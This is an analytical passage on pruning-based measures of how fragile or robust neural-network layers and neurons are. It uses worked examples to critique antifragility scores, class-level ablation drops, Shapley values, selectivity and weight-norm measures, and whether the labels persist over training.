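Accuracy also has to be on a scale that starts at 1. Dividing the accuracy at each threshold by the intact network's accuracy gives the relative accuracy, $\bar\beta_i=A_i/A_0$. The parameter score for clean images is the sum of the gaps between the two curves, multiplied by the step:

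$$r_x=\sum_i\left(\bar\beta_i-\bar\phi_i\right)\Delta\alpha.$$

This is roughly the area between the curves, counted as positive where the network does better than the baseline and negative where it does worse. With a tolerance $\tau$, a layer is fragile if its score is below $-\tau$, robust if it is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and antifragile if it is above $\tau$.

A coarse version with a step of 0.25 has only five thresholds. Suppose two layers lose the same shares of their weights at these thresholds, but the network's accuracy responds differently:

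| Threshold | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Baseline | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer A, relative accuracy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer A, gap | 0 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer B, relative accuracy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer B, gap | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gaps for layer A add up to 0.58, so its score is $0.58\times0.25=+0.145$. The gaps for layer B add up to −0.5, which gives a score of −0.125. At any tolerance below 0.125, layer A is antifragile and layer B is fragile.

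The pulse filter's bands cover each weight exactly once, so the shares removed add up to 1 over the whole sweep. Under the same formula, a layer that kept full accuracy throughout would have gaps adding up to 1, and with 25 steps it would score only 0.04. Pulse scores therefore can't be compared with high-pass scores on the same scale.

### Antifragile without any improvement

Layer A is antifragile, yet the network lost accuracy at every step. By the time half the layer's weights were removed, the network had lost a fifth of its accuracy. The positive score means only that accuracy fell more slowly than the number of weights.

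This property is weaker than the word "antifragile" suggests. Pravin and colleagues take the term from Nassim Taleb and Raphael Douady, who use it for a system that gets better under stress, and their conclusion states that antifragile parameters cause an increase in performance. Ojha similarly told an audience in 2024 that performance improves when antifragile parameters are disturbed. Both statements are true if the improvement is relative to the baseline, but the score does not establish that accuracy is higher than in the intact network.

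Pravin and colleagues report that removing weights occasionally raised accuracy, on clean or attacked images. Such a gain appears as a relative accuracy above 1 at some threshold, so anyone claiming one needs the curve as well as the score. A single rise above 1 could also be sampling noise, as could any drop in accuracy.

"Redundant" would be a more accurate word for layer A. The network has more weights there than it needs for most of its accuracy, so the layer is a good place to save memory. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, which Ojha supervised, Chandresh Pravin recommends removing antifragile parameters in particular when designing compact networks. This advice makes sense for a layer that tolerates losing weights, whether or not losing them improves anything. But it doesn't extend to deleting the whole layer, because the network's accuracy falls to chance when all of layer A's weights are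 removed.

The score can measure actual improvement if the baseline is the unfiltered network. Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the filters to networks that had learned by trial and error to control a simulated walker, hopper or runner. They measured reward instead of accuracy and compared it with the unfiltered network's reward, so a positive score means removing weights helped. They filtered weights by absolute value, ignoring sign. Removing the largest weights raised the reward at some thresholds for the walker and the hopper. Removing the smallest lowered it sharply at every threshold, but most weights were small, so even a low threshold removed most of the network. The gains are closer to antifragility in Taleb's sense than anything in layer A's score, although they occurred only at certain thresholds, and a network's reward varies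 between attempts.

### Robust no longer means harmless to remove

The choice of baseline also changed the meaning of "robust". In *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, a neuron was robust if removing it changed accuracy little. In the later method, a layer is robust if its score is near zero, which happens if accuracy falls in proportion to the weights removed. Removing half the weights from a layer that follows this baseline closely would cut the network's accuracy by about half, so the layer would not be robust in the 2021 sense.

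If removing a layer's weights did no harm, its relative accuracy would be 1 at all five thresholds. With the shares in the table, the gaps would be 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the score would be +0.625, the highest possible without an improvement in accuracy. A layer that is robust in the older sense would therefore fall at the far end of the antifragile range.

Descriptions of robust parameters still do not fully match the formal definition. In their abstract and conclusion, Pravin and colleagues describe robust parameters as ones whose removal leaves performance unchanged, or within a tolerance such as ±2%. Ojha likewise describes performance as stable when robust parameters are disturbed. Under the formal definition, however, a perfectly robust layer can fall outside a 2% tolerance once slightly more than 2% of its weights are removed. Someone who read "robust" in the older sense and pruned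 those layers first would lose accuracy that they could have kept by starting with the antifragile ones.

A score near zero doesn't guarantee a proportional decline, because gaps of opposite sign cancel. Suppose removing the same shares of weights from a third layer leaves relative accuracies of 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The gaps are 0, −0.2, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.1, which add up to zero. The layer therefore counts as robust at any tolerance, even though removing the first tenth of its weights lowers accuracy by 30%. The written definitions require a layer to be above, within or below the limits "for all magnitudes of the applied stress", but the formulas use only the total. Layer B likewise counts as fragile even though its last gap is positive.

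There is still a reasonable case for the proportional baseline. Without it, a layer could look fragile merely because the filter removed more of its weights at an early threshold. Subtracting the share that remains makes layers of different sizes and weight distributions comparable. But nothing about how networks are built gives reason to expect a proportional decline. Networks often have more weights than they need, which is why pruning works, so a positive score may be normal.

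Removing the same number of weights at random from the same layer would give a more informative comparison than the proportional baseline. Suppose the high-pass filter removes half the weights and leaves a relative accuracy of 0.8. If random removal of half the weights also leaves 0.8, the layer tolerates losing weights in general. If random removal leaves 0.5, the weights that the filter removed were less important than average. The proportional baseline is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

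### The scores under attack

The method defines two more scores, which bring in adversarial attacks. Pravin and colleagues first adjust the size of the FGSM step for each network and dataset until accuracy on attacked images is about half its clean value. This makes the attacks comparable in effect, though not in size. They then repeat the filtering and measure accuracy on the attacked images, dividing it by the intact network's accuracy on those same images. With $\bar\beta_{\epsilon,i}$ for the resulting relative accuracy, the score for attacked data and the difference score are

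$$r_{x_\epsilon}=\sum_i\left(\bar\beta_{\epsilon,i}-\bar\phi_i\right)\Delta\alpha,\qquad
r_\epsilon=\sum_i\left(\bar\beta_{\epsilon,i}-\bar\beta_i\right)\Delta\alpha.$$

The baseline depends only on how many weights are gone, so it is the same for clean and attacked images. It cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$r_\epsilon=r_{x_\epsilon}-r_x.$$

The difference score therefore needs no further experiment. Suppose layer A's relative accuracy on attacked images is 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Its attacked-data score is +0.075, and the difference score is $0.075-0.145=-0.07$. The difference is negative because, at the second and third thresholds, removing weights reduced accuracy proportionally more on attacked images than on clean ones.

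Directly below the formula, the preprint says that a negative difference score means better performance on attacked images than on clean images. This contradicts the formula, which subtracts performance on clean images from performance on attacked images, so a negative score means worse performance on attacked images. The −0.07 above therefore has opposite interpretations depending on whether the reader follows the text or the formula.

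Other passages conflict on which parameters are fragile. In the review of earlier work, parameters are fragile when filtering them hurts performance on attacked images more than on clean ones. That agrees with the formula if negative scores mark the fragile ones. In the passage on selective retraining, a proposed defense that excludes fragile layers from further training, parameters are fragile when filtering them hurts clean performance more. Fragile layers also have negative scores in that passage, which agrees with the verbal explanation and contradicts the formula. Someone reproducing the defense from the formula could therefore freeze the layers that should be retrained according to the text.

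Until the sign of the difference score is settled, it is safest to state which relative accuracy fell further, clean or attacked, and leave out the label. The clean-data and attacked-data scores do not have this problem because their signs mean the same thing in the formulas and in the text.

Pravin and colleagues generate the attacked images from the intact network and then show the same images to its filtered versions. FGSM uses the gradients of one particular network, and a network missing half of a layer may have quite different gradients. Accuracy on the attacked images may therefore stay high because the attack was computed for a different network, rather than because the removed weights had made the intact network vulnerable. Recomputing the attack at every threshold would distinguish these explanations, but it would require the gradients of every filtered network.

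### What moves a score besides the layer

A layer's score depends on how the network responds to removing weights and on several features of the measuring scale. Some of those features can change whether the layer is labelled fragile or robust, even if the network relies on it just as much as before.

Trained weights usually cluster around zero. If a layer's weights are normally distributed and the range extends four standard deviations to each side, a step of 0.04 covers about a third of a standard deviation. The middle seven of the 25 steps then remove almost three quarters of the weights, and the nine steps on each side remove the rest. Most of the transition from a working layer to an empty one may happen within a few tests, and the curve between those tests is unknown. Pravin and colleagues recommend using more steps when computing resources allow.

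Because the extremes set the range, a single unusual weight can stretch the whole scale. Take a layer whose weights run from −0.4 to 0.4 and whose score on CIFAR10 is −0.05. If one weight grew to 1.2, the range would double. The first half of the sweep would now remove everything except that weight, and the second half would test an almost empty layer again and again. Assume that the network guesses during this second half. With an intact accuracy of about 76%, guessing among ten classes gives a relative accuracy of $10/76\approx0.13$, while the baseline is practically zero. The new score is roughly

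$$\frac{-0.05}{2}+\frac{0.13}{2}=+0.04.$$

At a tolerance of 0.02, one weight among thousands has turned a fragile layer into an antifragile one.

Choosing thresholds by the share of weights removed, say 4% at a time, would prevent this. The baseline would become a straight line, and an outlier would count as one weight like any other. If we join the points in the table with straight lines and measure the area against the share removed, layer A scores about +0.17 and layer B about −0.19, so both keep their labels. The researchers already have such curves. Ojha shows filtered performance plotted against the fraction of weights retained, and for some layers a relatively small fraction was enough for adequate performance.

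Guessing also raises the score, as the calculation with the outlier shows. A network that has lost all useful information can still guess one answer in ten correctly on MNIST or CIFAR10, but only one in 200 on Tiny ImageNet. If a network with a clean accuracy of 76% guesses during half of the sweep, this adds about 0.07 to its score on CIFAR10. On Tiny ImageNet, it would add less than 0.01 at any clean accuracy above 25%. Layers can therefore look more antifragile on a dataset with fewer classes, even when the network depends on them just as much.

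The same thing happens between clean and attacked images. The attack halves the intact network's accuracy, so the relative accuracy of guessing doubles, from 0.13 to $10/38\approx0.26$ on CIFAR10. If the network is guessing for half the sweep, this raises the difference score by about 0.07, regardless of whether the attack exploits particular weights. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both the filtered and the intact accuracy before dividing would remove this contribution. Relative accuracy would then start at 1 and fall to 0 when the network was guessing, whatever the number of classes. Batch normalization and parallel paths can keep accuracy above guessing even when a layer is empty, and this remaining accuracy would still count towards the score.

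### How close to zero is robust?

The number of robust layers depends on the tolerance, so a count means little unless the tolerance is given with it. At a tolerance of zero, a layer is robust only if it matches the baseline exactly in total, so almost every layer is either fragile or antifragile. At 0.13, layer B in the example becomes robust while layer A remains antifragile, and at 0.15 both are robust.

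The ±2% example doesn't apply directly to these scores, because they accumulate over the whole sweep. A score of 0.02 corresponds to an average gap of about 0.02 in relative accuracy, which could come from a small gap at all 26 thresholds or a gap of about 0.5 at just one.

Normalization also makes the scores harder to interpret. The researchers rescale the clean and attacked scores to lie between −0.5 and +0.5 and rescale the difference scores separately, but they don't give a formula. If they divide all scores by one constant, the scores keep their signs, but a tolerance chosen for the raw scores no longer has the same meaning. If they also shift the scores, a layer near zero could change its label. Because they rescale the difference scores separately, subtracting one plotted score from the other may not give the plotted difference, so readers can't always check it against the other two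 plots.

### A score for the layer, not for its neurons

Filtering the whole network at once makes layers hard to compare, because their weights can have very different sizes. In these experiments, the starting weights come from a range whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the kernel's number of inputs. Some kernels in a standard ResNet-18 have 64 inputs and others have 4,608, so the starting range is about 8.5 times as wide for the smaller kernels. The three convolutions with 4,608 inputs per kernel hold more than 60% of the network's weights. At the start of training, a 25-step sweep over the full range would remove all the weights in these three layers in about three steps. Training changes these numbers, but the global score still depends on how weight sizes differ between layers as well as on how important each layer is to the network.

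Filtering a single layer avoids that problem, but it still doesn't identify any neurons, because the filter removes weights from many kernels at once. It can also damage some kernels much more than others. If one essential kernel contains the layer's most negative weights, the high-pass filter removes them in the first few steps, and the layer may score as fragile even though the network could do without most of the layer's other kernels. The low-pass filter might reach the same kernel much later and give a different score.

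Conversely, an antifragile layer can contain a fragile neuron. Suppose the filter strips many redundant kernels but leaves one indispensable kernel largely intact until late in the sweep. Accuracy stays well above the baseline, so the layer gets a positive score, even though removing that one kernel from the intact network would greatly reduce accuracy. To find such a neuron, an experimenter still has to remove the layer's kernels one at a time.

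## What an accuracy drop hides

Removing neurons one at a time can make a neuron look robust even when it matters a great deal. Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so a large drop in accuracy on one class can barely change it. Another neuron may also make up for the missing one, so the damage appears only when both are removed.

### Losses on a single class

In 2018, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* examined AlexNet, an early deep convolutional classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in its fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

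Each class had 200 test images, so the overall drop is the plain average of the class accuracy drops:

$$d=\frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}d_c.$$

The 23 points lost on youth hostels add only 0.06 points to the overall drop. With a tolerance of 2 points, a neuron could still count as robust if removing it cut accuracy on seven classes from 100% to zero. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, a 20-point loss on one class would reach that tolerance. Gains on some classes can also offset losses on others. In the small digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues tested in 2019, removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

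Many other neurons showed the same pattern as the bed neuron. Across the three AlexNet layers plotted, removing a single neuron never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Yet for more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop for a class was 50 points. Every neuron in that layer would count as robust under a 2-point tolerance on overall accuracy, but most would count as fragile under a 10-point tolerance on the worst-hit class.

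The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes can also be due to chance. If removing a neuron changed ten answers in every class, and each change was equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, the worst class would typically show a net loss of eight to ten images, or 4 to 5 points, even though the neuron made no real difference to any class. Chance could therefore explain a 4-point drop, but a 23-point drop is far too large. The researchers also tested networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images in each, so a single image there changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

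To find out how many neurons each scene class depends on, the researchers then removed neurons from the fifth layer one after another, always choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Class accuracy fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of neurons at random made almost no difference. If the researchers chose the neurons and measured the drops on the same images, the figures are somewhat too high, but that would hardly explain a gap of 40 points. Most of a class's accuracy therefore seems to depend on a small group of neurons, and the group differs from class to class.

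### Neurons that cover for each other

Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, the largest drop from any single removal among the 20 neurons in the digit classifier's first layer. Removing neuron 6 lowered it by 1.4 points, and removing neuron 11, 13 or 18 had about as little effect. Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons in pairs and found that removing a pair could lower accuracy by more than the sum of the two single drops. The excess was largest for neurons 4 and 16. When neurons 12 and 19 were both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s. It had classified those same images correctly when either neuron was removed alone.

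The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that both neurons carry the same information. That is plausible, but neurons that carry different information could produce the same result. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 1.0, and two neurons that respond to different parts of the digit each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays correct, but removing both changes the lead to −0.2 and makes the answer wrong. In either case, both neurons look robust when removed alone. To show that they carry the same information, an experimenter would also have to compare their outputs.

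Dropout, a common training method that switches off a random share of neurons at each step, can encourage redundancy. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network trained this way could copy information into just enough neurons to withstand the usual losses. It would then tolerate the removal of any single neuron but still depend heavily on the copies as a group. In their tests on MNIST, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy on the training images until the share of removed neurons passed the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels.

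In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applying dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer during training also greatly reduced the worst drop in class accuracy for all of that layer's neurons. But the worst drops in the fourth layer grew, and the network as a whole was 2% less accurate. A neuron may therefore look robust because of how the network was trained, even if the class it helps identify is no easier to recognize.

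Later work found extensive redundancy in larger networks. In 2023, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and kept a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in its last layer before the class scores (*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*). They trained new output weights on those neurons to classify CIFAR10, and accuracy came within 5% of what all 2,048 achieved. Because the output weights were new, the experiment measures how much information remains in the kept neurons, rather than how much accuracy the network would lose with its original output weights. The redundancy also depended on the layer's width. In a version of the network with only eight neurons in that layer, about 90% of them were needed to come close to full accuracy. The smaller sets lost accuracy mainly on a few classes, so here too an overall average would understate the damage.

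Recovery after retraining is weaker evidence of redundancy. Meyes and colleagues tested this recovery in VGG-19, a much larger classifier than their digit network. After they removed a quarter of the neurons from one layer, a single epoch of training brought top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the five highest scores) to within 1 point of its original value. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer was gone, and the network still recovered to within 4 points. This shows that the remaining neurons could learn to compensate for the missing ones, but it doesn't show that they could do so before retraining, so a neuron can be fragile in the trained network and still be easy to replace.

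### Testing neurons in groups

One response is to remove every pair of neurons in turn. A layer of 64 kernels has 2,016 pairs, and testing them all on 10,000 images would take about 20 million classifications, compared with 640,000 for single removals. But if three neurons carry the same information, removing any two of them looks harmless too, and there are 41,664 possible groups of three.

Cumulative ablation avoids this growth by removing neurons in sequence and recording accuracy after each removal. If the order is random, the resulting accuracy curve shows how much damage the network as a whole tolerates, but not which neurons matter. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying the seed and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images kept their accuracy longer as neurons were removed at random than the five that did worst.

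Removing neurons in order of some property makes the test more specific. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by how much information their outputs carried about the class. In the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer of a non-convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to remove roughly the 250 most informative neurons before the network lost all ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Removing a single neuron from such a layer would usually barely lower accuracy, even though the network needs the informative neurons as a group.

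Shapley values give each neuron a score of its own. The method imagines building up the network by adding neurons one at a time, and averages the accuracy that a neuron contributes over every possible order. For two neurons A and B, with $v$ for accuracy with only the listed neurons present, the score of A is

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\text{neither})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big].$$

The first bracket applies when A arrives first, the second when B is already there. A single ablation measures only the second.

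Suppose a network has to tell 8s from 3s and is tested on equal numbers of each. Neurons A and B both output 1 on every 8 and 0 on every 3, and the network answers "8" if either output is 1. Removing either neuron alone causes no accuracy drop, because the other still gives the right answer. Removing both makes the network always answer "3", which is right half the time. The network therefore needs at least one of them, but their individual accuracy drops don't show this.

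Amjad and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which neither neuron is informative alone but the two together determine the class. Suppose A and B each output 1 on half of the 8s and half of the 3s, but their outputs differ on every 8 and agree on every 3. The network classifies an image as an 8 when the outputs differ, so setting either output to zero reduces its accuracy to chance.

| Accuracy with | A and B are copies | A and B work only together |
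|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 100% | 100% |
| Only A, or only B | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Drop when A alone is removed | 0 points | 50 points |
| Shapley value of A | 25 points | 25 points |

The Shapley value corrects the misleading zero for the copies, but it is 25 points in both columns. Someone pruning the network could safely delete one neuron in the first case and neither in the second, but couldn't tell the two cases apart from the Shapley values alone. Shapley values are therefore best reported alongside the single-removal drops. A neuron with a high Shapley value and a drop near zero probably has a substitute.

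Calculating exact scores for 64 kernels would require measuring the network's accuracy with about 18 billion billion combinations of them. *Neuron Shapley* samples random combinations instead, so its scores are estimates. The scores also include each kernel's contributions to networks where most of the other kernels are missing, which may be weak evidence of its role in the intact network.

### Does a class-selective neuron matter more?

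If some simpler property of a neuron predicted its accuracy drop, experimenters could avoid most of this testing. An obvious candidate is class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class:

$$s=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average output on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average output on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. The value is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds only to one.

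Morcos and colleagues compared each neuron's selectivity with the rise in test loss when they removed it. On MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. The researchers concluded that selectivity predicts importance poorly and that highly selective neurons might even be harmful.

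*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* was partly a reply to that conclusion. Its AlexNet results agreed with it on overall accuracy, where removing more selective neurons did less damage. But for the worst-hit class, removing more selective neurons did more damage. The AlexNet researchers call this relationship particularly strong, while Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. At that size, selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the neurons' ranks. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant.

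Amjad and colleagues offer a different explanation for the original result. In their networks, neurons in deeper layers were more selective and also more redundant. Comparing neurons across the whole network can therefore make selectivity look useless or harmful, because the more selective neurons have more substitutes. When they ranked the neurons within each layer separately, removing the selective ones usually did more damage than removing neurons at random. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

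The paradox can't fully explain the earlier findings, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and found no positive relationship. But Amjad and colleagues used only fully connected networks, and their result was clear only for those with ReLUs. It was weaker with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. The relationship between selectivity and fragility therefore probably depends on the type of network.

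Ablation can show what happens when a trained network loses a selective neuron, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. To test whether networks need them, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that rewarded or penalized average selectivity, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A separate check confirmed that the penalty hadn't just moved the selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons.

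A network can therefore classify well with hardly any selective neurons. But the experiment changed whole networks and did not measure accuracy drops for single neurons, so the low-selectivity networks may have had as many fragile neurons as before, or fewer.

### Weight norm and weight change

The L1 norm of a neuron's weights is even easier to calculate. It is the sum of their absolute values, which is 6 for the edge kernel. In the AlexNet experiments, a larger norm went with larger drops in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. It was the only measure tested there that predicted both. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on pruning research, also name it as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance.

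However, the norm can mislead for the same reason that the variance of a neuron's output can. In a ReLU network without batch normalization, rescaling a neuron can double its norm without changing any prediction or the neuron's accuracy drop. With batch normalization, the size of the incoming weights matters even less, because normalization divides it out. So the norm's success in AlexNet, which was tested without batch normalization, may not carry over to a ResNet.

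Meyes and colleagues tried another measure, the change in a neuron's weights during training. For each first-layer neuron in the digit classifier, they used the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the distribution of its 784 incoming weights before and after training. Removing a neuron generally reduced accuracy more when its weight distribution had changed more. The distributions for neurons 6, 11, 13 and 18, the four whose removal mattered least, had not changed significantly. The trend held, with few exceptions, in 20 further networks with other seeds.

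This result makes sense because a neuron that training has barely changed is still close to random. But the test mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than the other, so it misses some kinds of change. If training doubled all of a neuron's weights, both positive and negative, the test could report no change. It would also miss a complete rearrangement of the same 784 values, which could turn a random pattern into a useful one. Measuring the distance between the old and new weights at each position would detect both changes.

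### Large weights taken one at a time

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether large weights are the important ones. They call single weights "neurons", so none of their results is an accuracy drop for a neuron in the usual sense. They ran three experiments on LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet (60,000 photographs in 100 classes).

The first was the comparison of rankings described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the top 10% by size and the top 10% by accuracy loss shared slightly more than a quarter of their members. In an extra test in the appendix, which used LeNet-5 trained on price charts of futures contracts, they shared 42%, so the abstract's "about 25% at most" doesn't cover all of the paper's results. Noise is one possible reason for the difference. It makes the accuracy ranking in the much larger ResNets partly random and pulls their overlap down towards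 the 10% expected by chance, so the true overlap in the ResNets could be higher than the measured one.

The overlaps reported for smaller weights don't fit the paper's formula. The researchers divide both rankings into ten equal bands and count the weights that appear in the top $m$ bands of both. If $C_m$ is that count and $n$ is the number of weights in one band, the overlap for band $m$ is $(C_m-C_{m-1})/n$. With all ten bands included, the count covers every weight in the network, so the ten overlaps must average 1. But the values reported on CIFAR-10 are never much above 0.25. They are probably the share of weights that each band in one ranking has in common with the same band in the other, which would be 10% by chance. The two calculations are identical for the top band, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result. The researchers also point out that on the futures charts the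 smallest weights had a higher overlap than middling ones, 10% compared with 3% to 9%. If chance is 10%, this isn't evidence that the smallest weights are important.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed all the weights in a size band at once. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in a ResNet-18 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 45.18 points. The same change lowered accuracy by 14.70 points for the next 10%, 1.27 for the smallest 10%, and 6.33 for a random 10% of all weights. Multiplying or dividing the weights gave even larger differences, but the researchers acknowledge that this moves large weights further. The fairer additive test still shows that the largest weights matter a great deal as a group, even though many of them do little damage when changed alone.

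The third experiment tested whether a network could recover after the researchers set one band of weights to zero, kept them at zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. Networks recovered from losing any band except the largest 10% of weights. The abstract gives the lasting loss as 10–20%, but the results section reports that both ResNets stayed at around 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers divided the top 10% more finely, the lasting damage in the ResNets came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands of large weights.

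Chen and colleagues suggest that these extreme weights occupy critical points in the network, and concede that removing them may also have reduced its capacity to learn. Lost capacity seems unlikely to keep a network at guessing level, since nearly all of the weights could still change and the same ResNets recovered from losing other bands that contained many more weights. The zeros more likely blocked the signal altogether.

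Batch normalization could cause that. Its learned scales $\gamma$ usually start at 1, much larger than typical kernel weights. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its 11 million weights, and a ResNet-50 has 26,560, about 0.1%. If the ranking included these scales, they would rank at the top. Fixing them all at zero would make every channel constant, so the network would output the same prediction for every image, however long it trained. LeNet-5, which has no batch normalization in its original form, stayed above guessing level after losing the largest 10% of its weights.

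The paper defines the ranked weights as entries of the filters, which should exclude the scales. But the PyTorch library stores both under the name "weight", so a script could easily collect them together. Repeating the third experiment without changing the scales would show whether the top 0.1% of filter weights are irreplaceable.

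## Whether the labels persist over training and across training runs

Some first-layer kernels stay fragile throughout training, while others are fragile only for part of it. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* shows this for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on MNIST and CIFAR10. The researchers repeated the one-by-one removals after several lengths of training and plotted the accuracy that remained without each kernel. The plot uses red circles for kernels that were fragile at every length and red crosses for those that were fragile at only some lengths.

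The researchers don't count the circles or the crosses, so it is hard to tell how far the persistence exceeds chance. Suppose they tested three lengths of training and 24 of the 64 kernels were fragile each time. (They used 10, 50 and 100 epochs in a related experiment but don't give the lengths for this plot.) If the labels at each length were independent, a kernel would be fragile at all three with probability $(24/64)^3\approx0.053$. Three or four kernels would then get a circle, about 17 would be fragile exactly twice and about 28 exactly once. If the labels persisted perfectly, the same 24 kernels would be fragile every time. Five circles would be close to what chance predicts, while 20 would be strong evidence of persistence.

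The number of circles also depends on how many training lengths the researchers tested, since each extra test is another chance for a kernel to lose its circle. A persistence rate is easier to interpret. If 16 of the 24 kernels that were fragile after 10 epochs were still fragile after 100, the rate would be 67%, compared with 37.5% by chance.

Matching kernels by number across tests makes sense only if all the tests follow a single training run. The researchers write that they examined the network at various stages of its training, which suggests a single run, but they don't state that the networks trained for different lengths shared a starting point. They also don't report repeating the experiment with other random seeds.

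Within one run, a label may persist only because late training hardly changes the kernel's weights, which makes the test after 100 epochs nearly a repeat of the test after 50. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) proposed correlating one network's features across training iterations to find out which settle early. Combining that measurement with the removals would distinguish a kernel that stayed the same from one that changed but was still fragile. Using the same test images each time can also inflate persistence, because the same few odd images may make a kernel look fragile in both tests. Testing each checkpoint on a different part of the test set would avoid this.

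A kernel can keep its label even if the accuracy drop from removing it changes greatly, because the threshold moves with the average accuracy after single-kernel removals. On CIFAR10, that average rose with training and then levelled off, while on MNIST it rose and then fell. A kernel could therefore stay fragile while its drop shrank from 5 points to 0.1, as long as the other kernels' drops shrank too.

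### Layer scores over 100 epochs

Pravin and colleagues report that the first convolutional layer and the last layer were fragile throughout the 100 epochs, but some whole networks changed labels. On Tiny ImageNet, ShuffleNet went from fragile to antifragile, and SqueezeNet's scores moved towards zero, which the researchers interpret as the network becoming robust.

SqueezeNet's change could come from the scale of measurement, because a few weights that grow during training can widen the range that the filter sweeps through. On Tiny ImageNet, where guessing adds almost nothing to the score, doubling the range would roughly halve a negative score, for example from −0.10 to −0.05. The network would then look more robust even if it depended on its weights as much as before. A wider range can't explain ShuffleNet's change by itself, because it moves a negative score toward zero without making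 it clearly positive. Publishing the weight range at each checkpoint would show whether a wider range caused the change in SqueezeNet's scores.

### Why kernel 12 has no counterpart numbered 12

A layer doesn't need its neurons in any particular order. Take two neurons that output 3 and 5 on some image, and a neuron in the next layer that gives them weights of 2 and −1. It receives $2\times3-1\times5=1$. If the two neurons swap places and their outgoing weights move with them, it receives $-1\times5+2\times3$, which is also 1. In general, for any matrix $P$ that only reorders neurons,

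$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)=\left(W_2P^{\top}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}\left(PW_1x\right),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the layer. The ReLU treats each neuron separately, so reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it, and $P^{\top}$ undoes the change. With batch normalization, each channel's stored mean, variance, scale and shift must move with its kernel. In a ResNet-18, the first layer's channels also pass along a shortcut, so later layers that add to those channels need the same reordering.

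The kernels in a 64-kernel layer can be arranged in 64! (about $10^{89}$) orders, all of which give the same predictions. Training doesn't favor any order, because every kernel's starting weights come from the same random distribution. A left-edge detector could end up as kernel 12 in one run and kernel 40 in the next. Comparing the fragile labels of two runs by kernel number would therefore show no more agreement than chance, even if both runs had learned exactly the same features.

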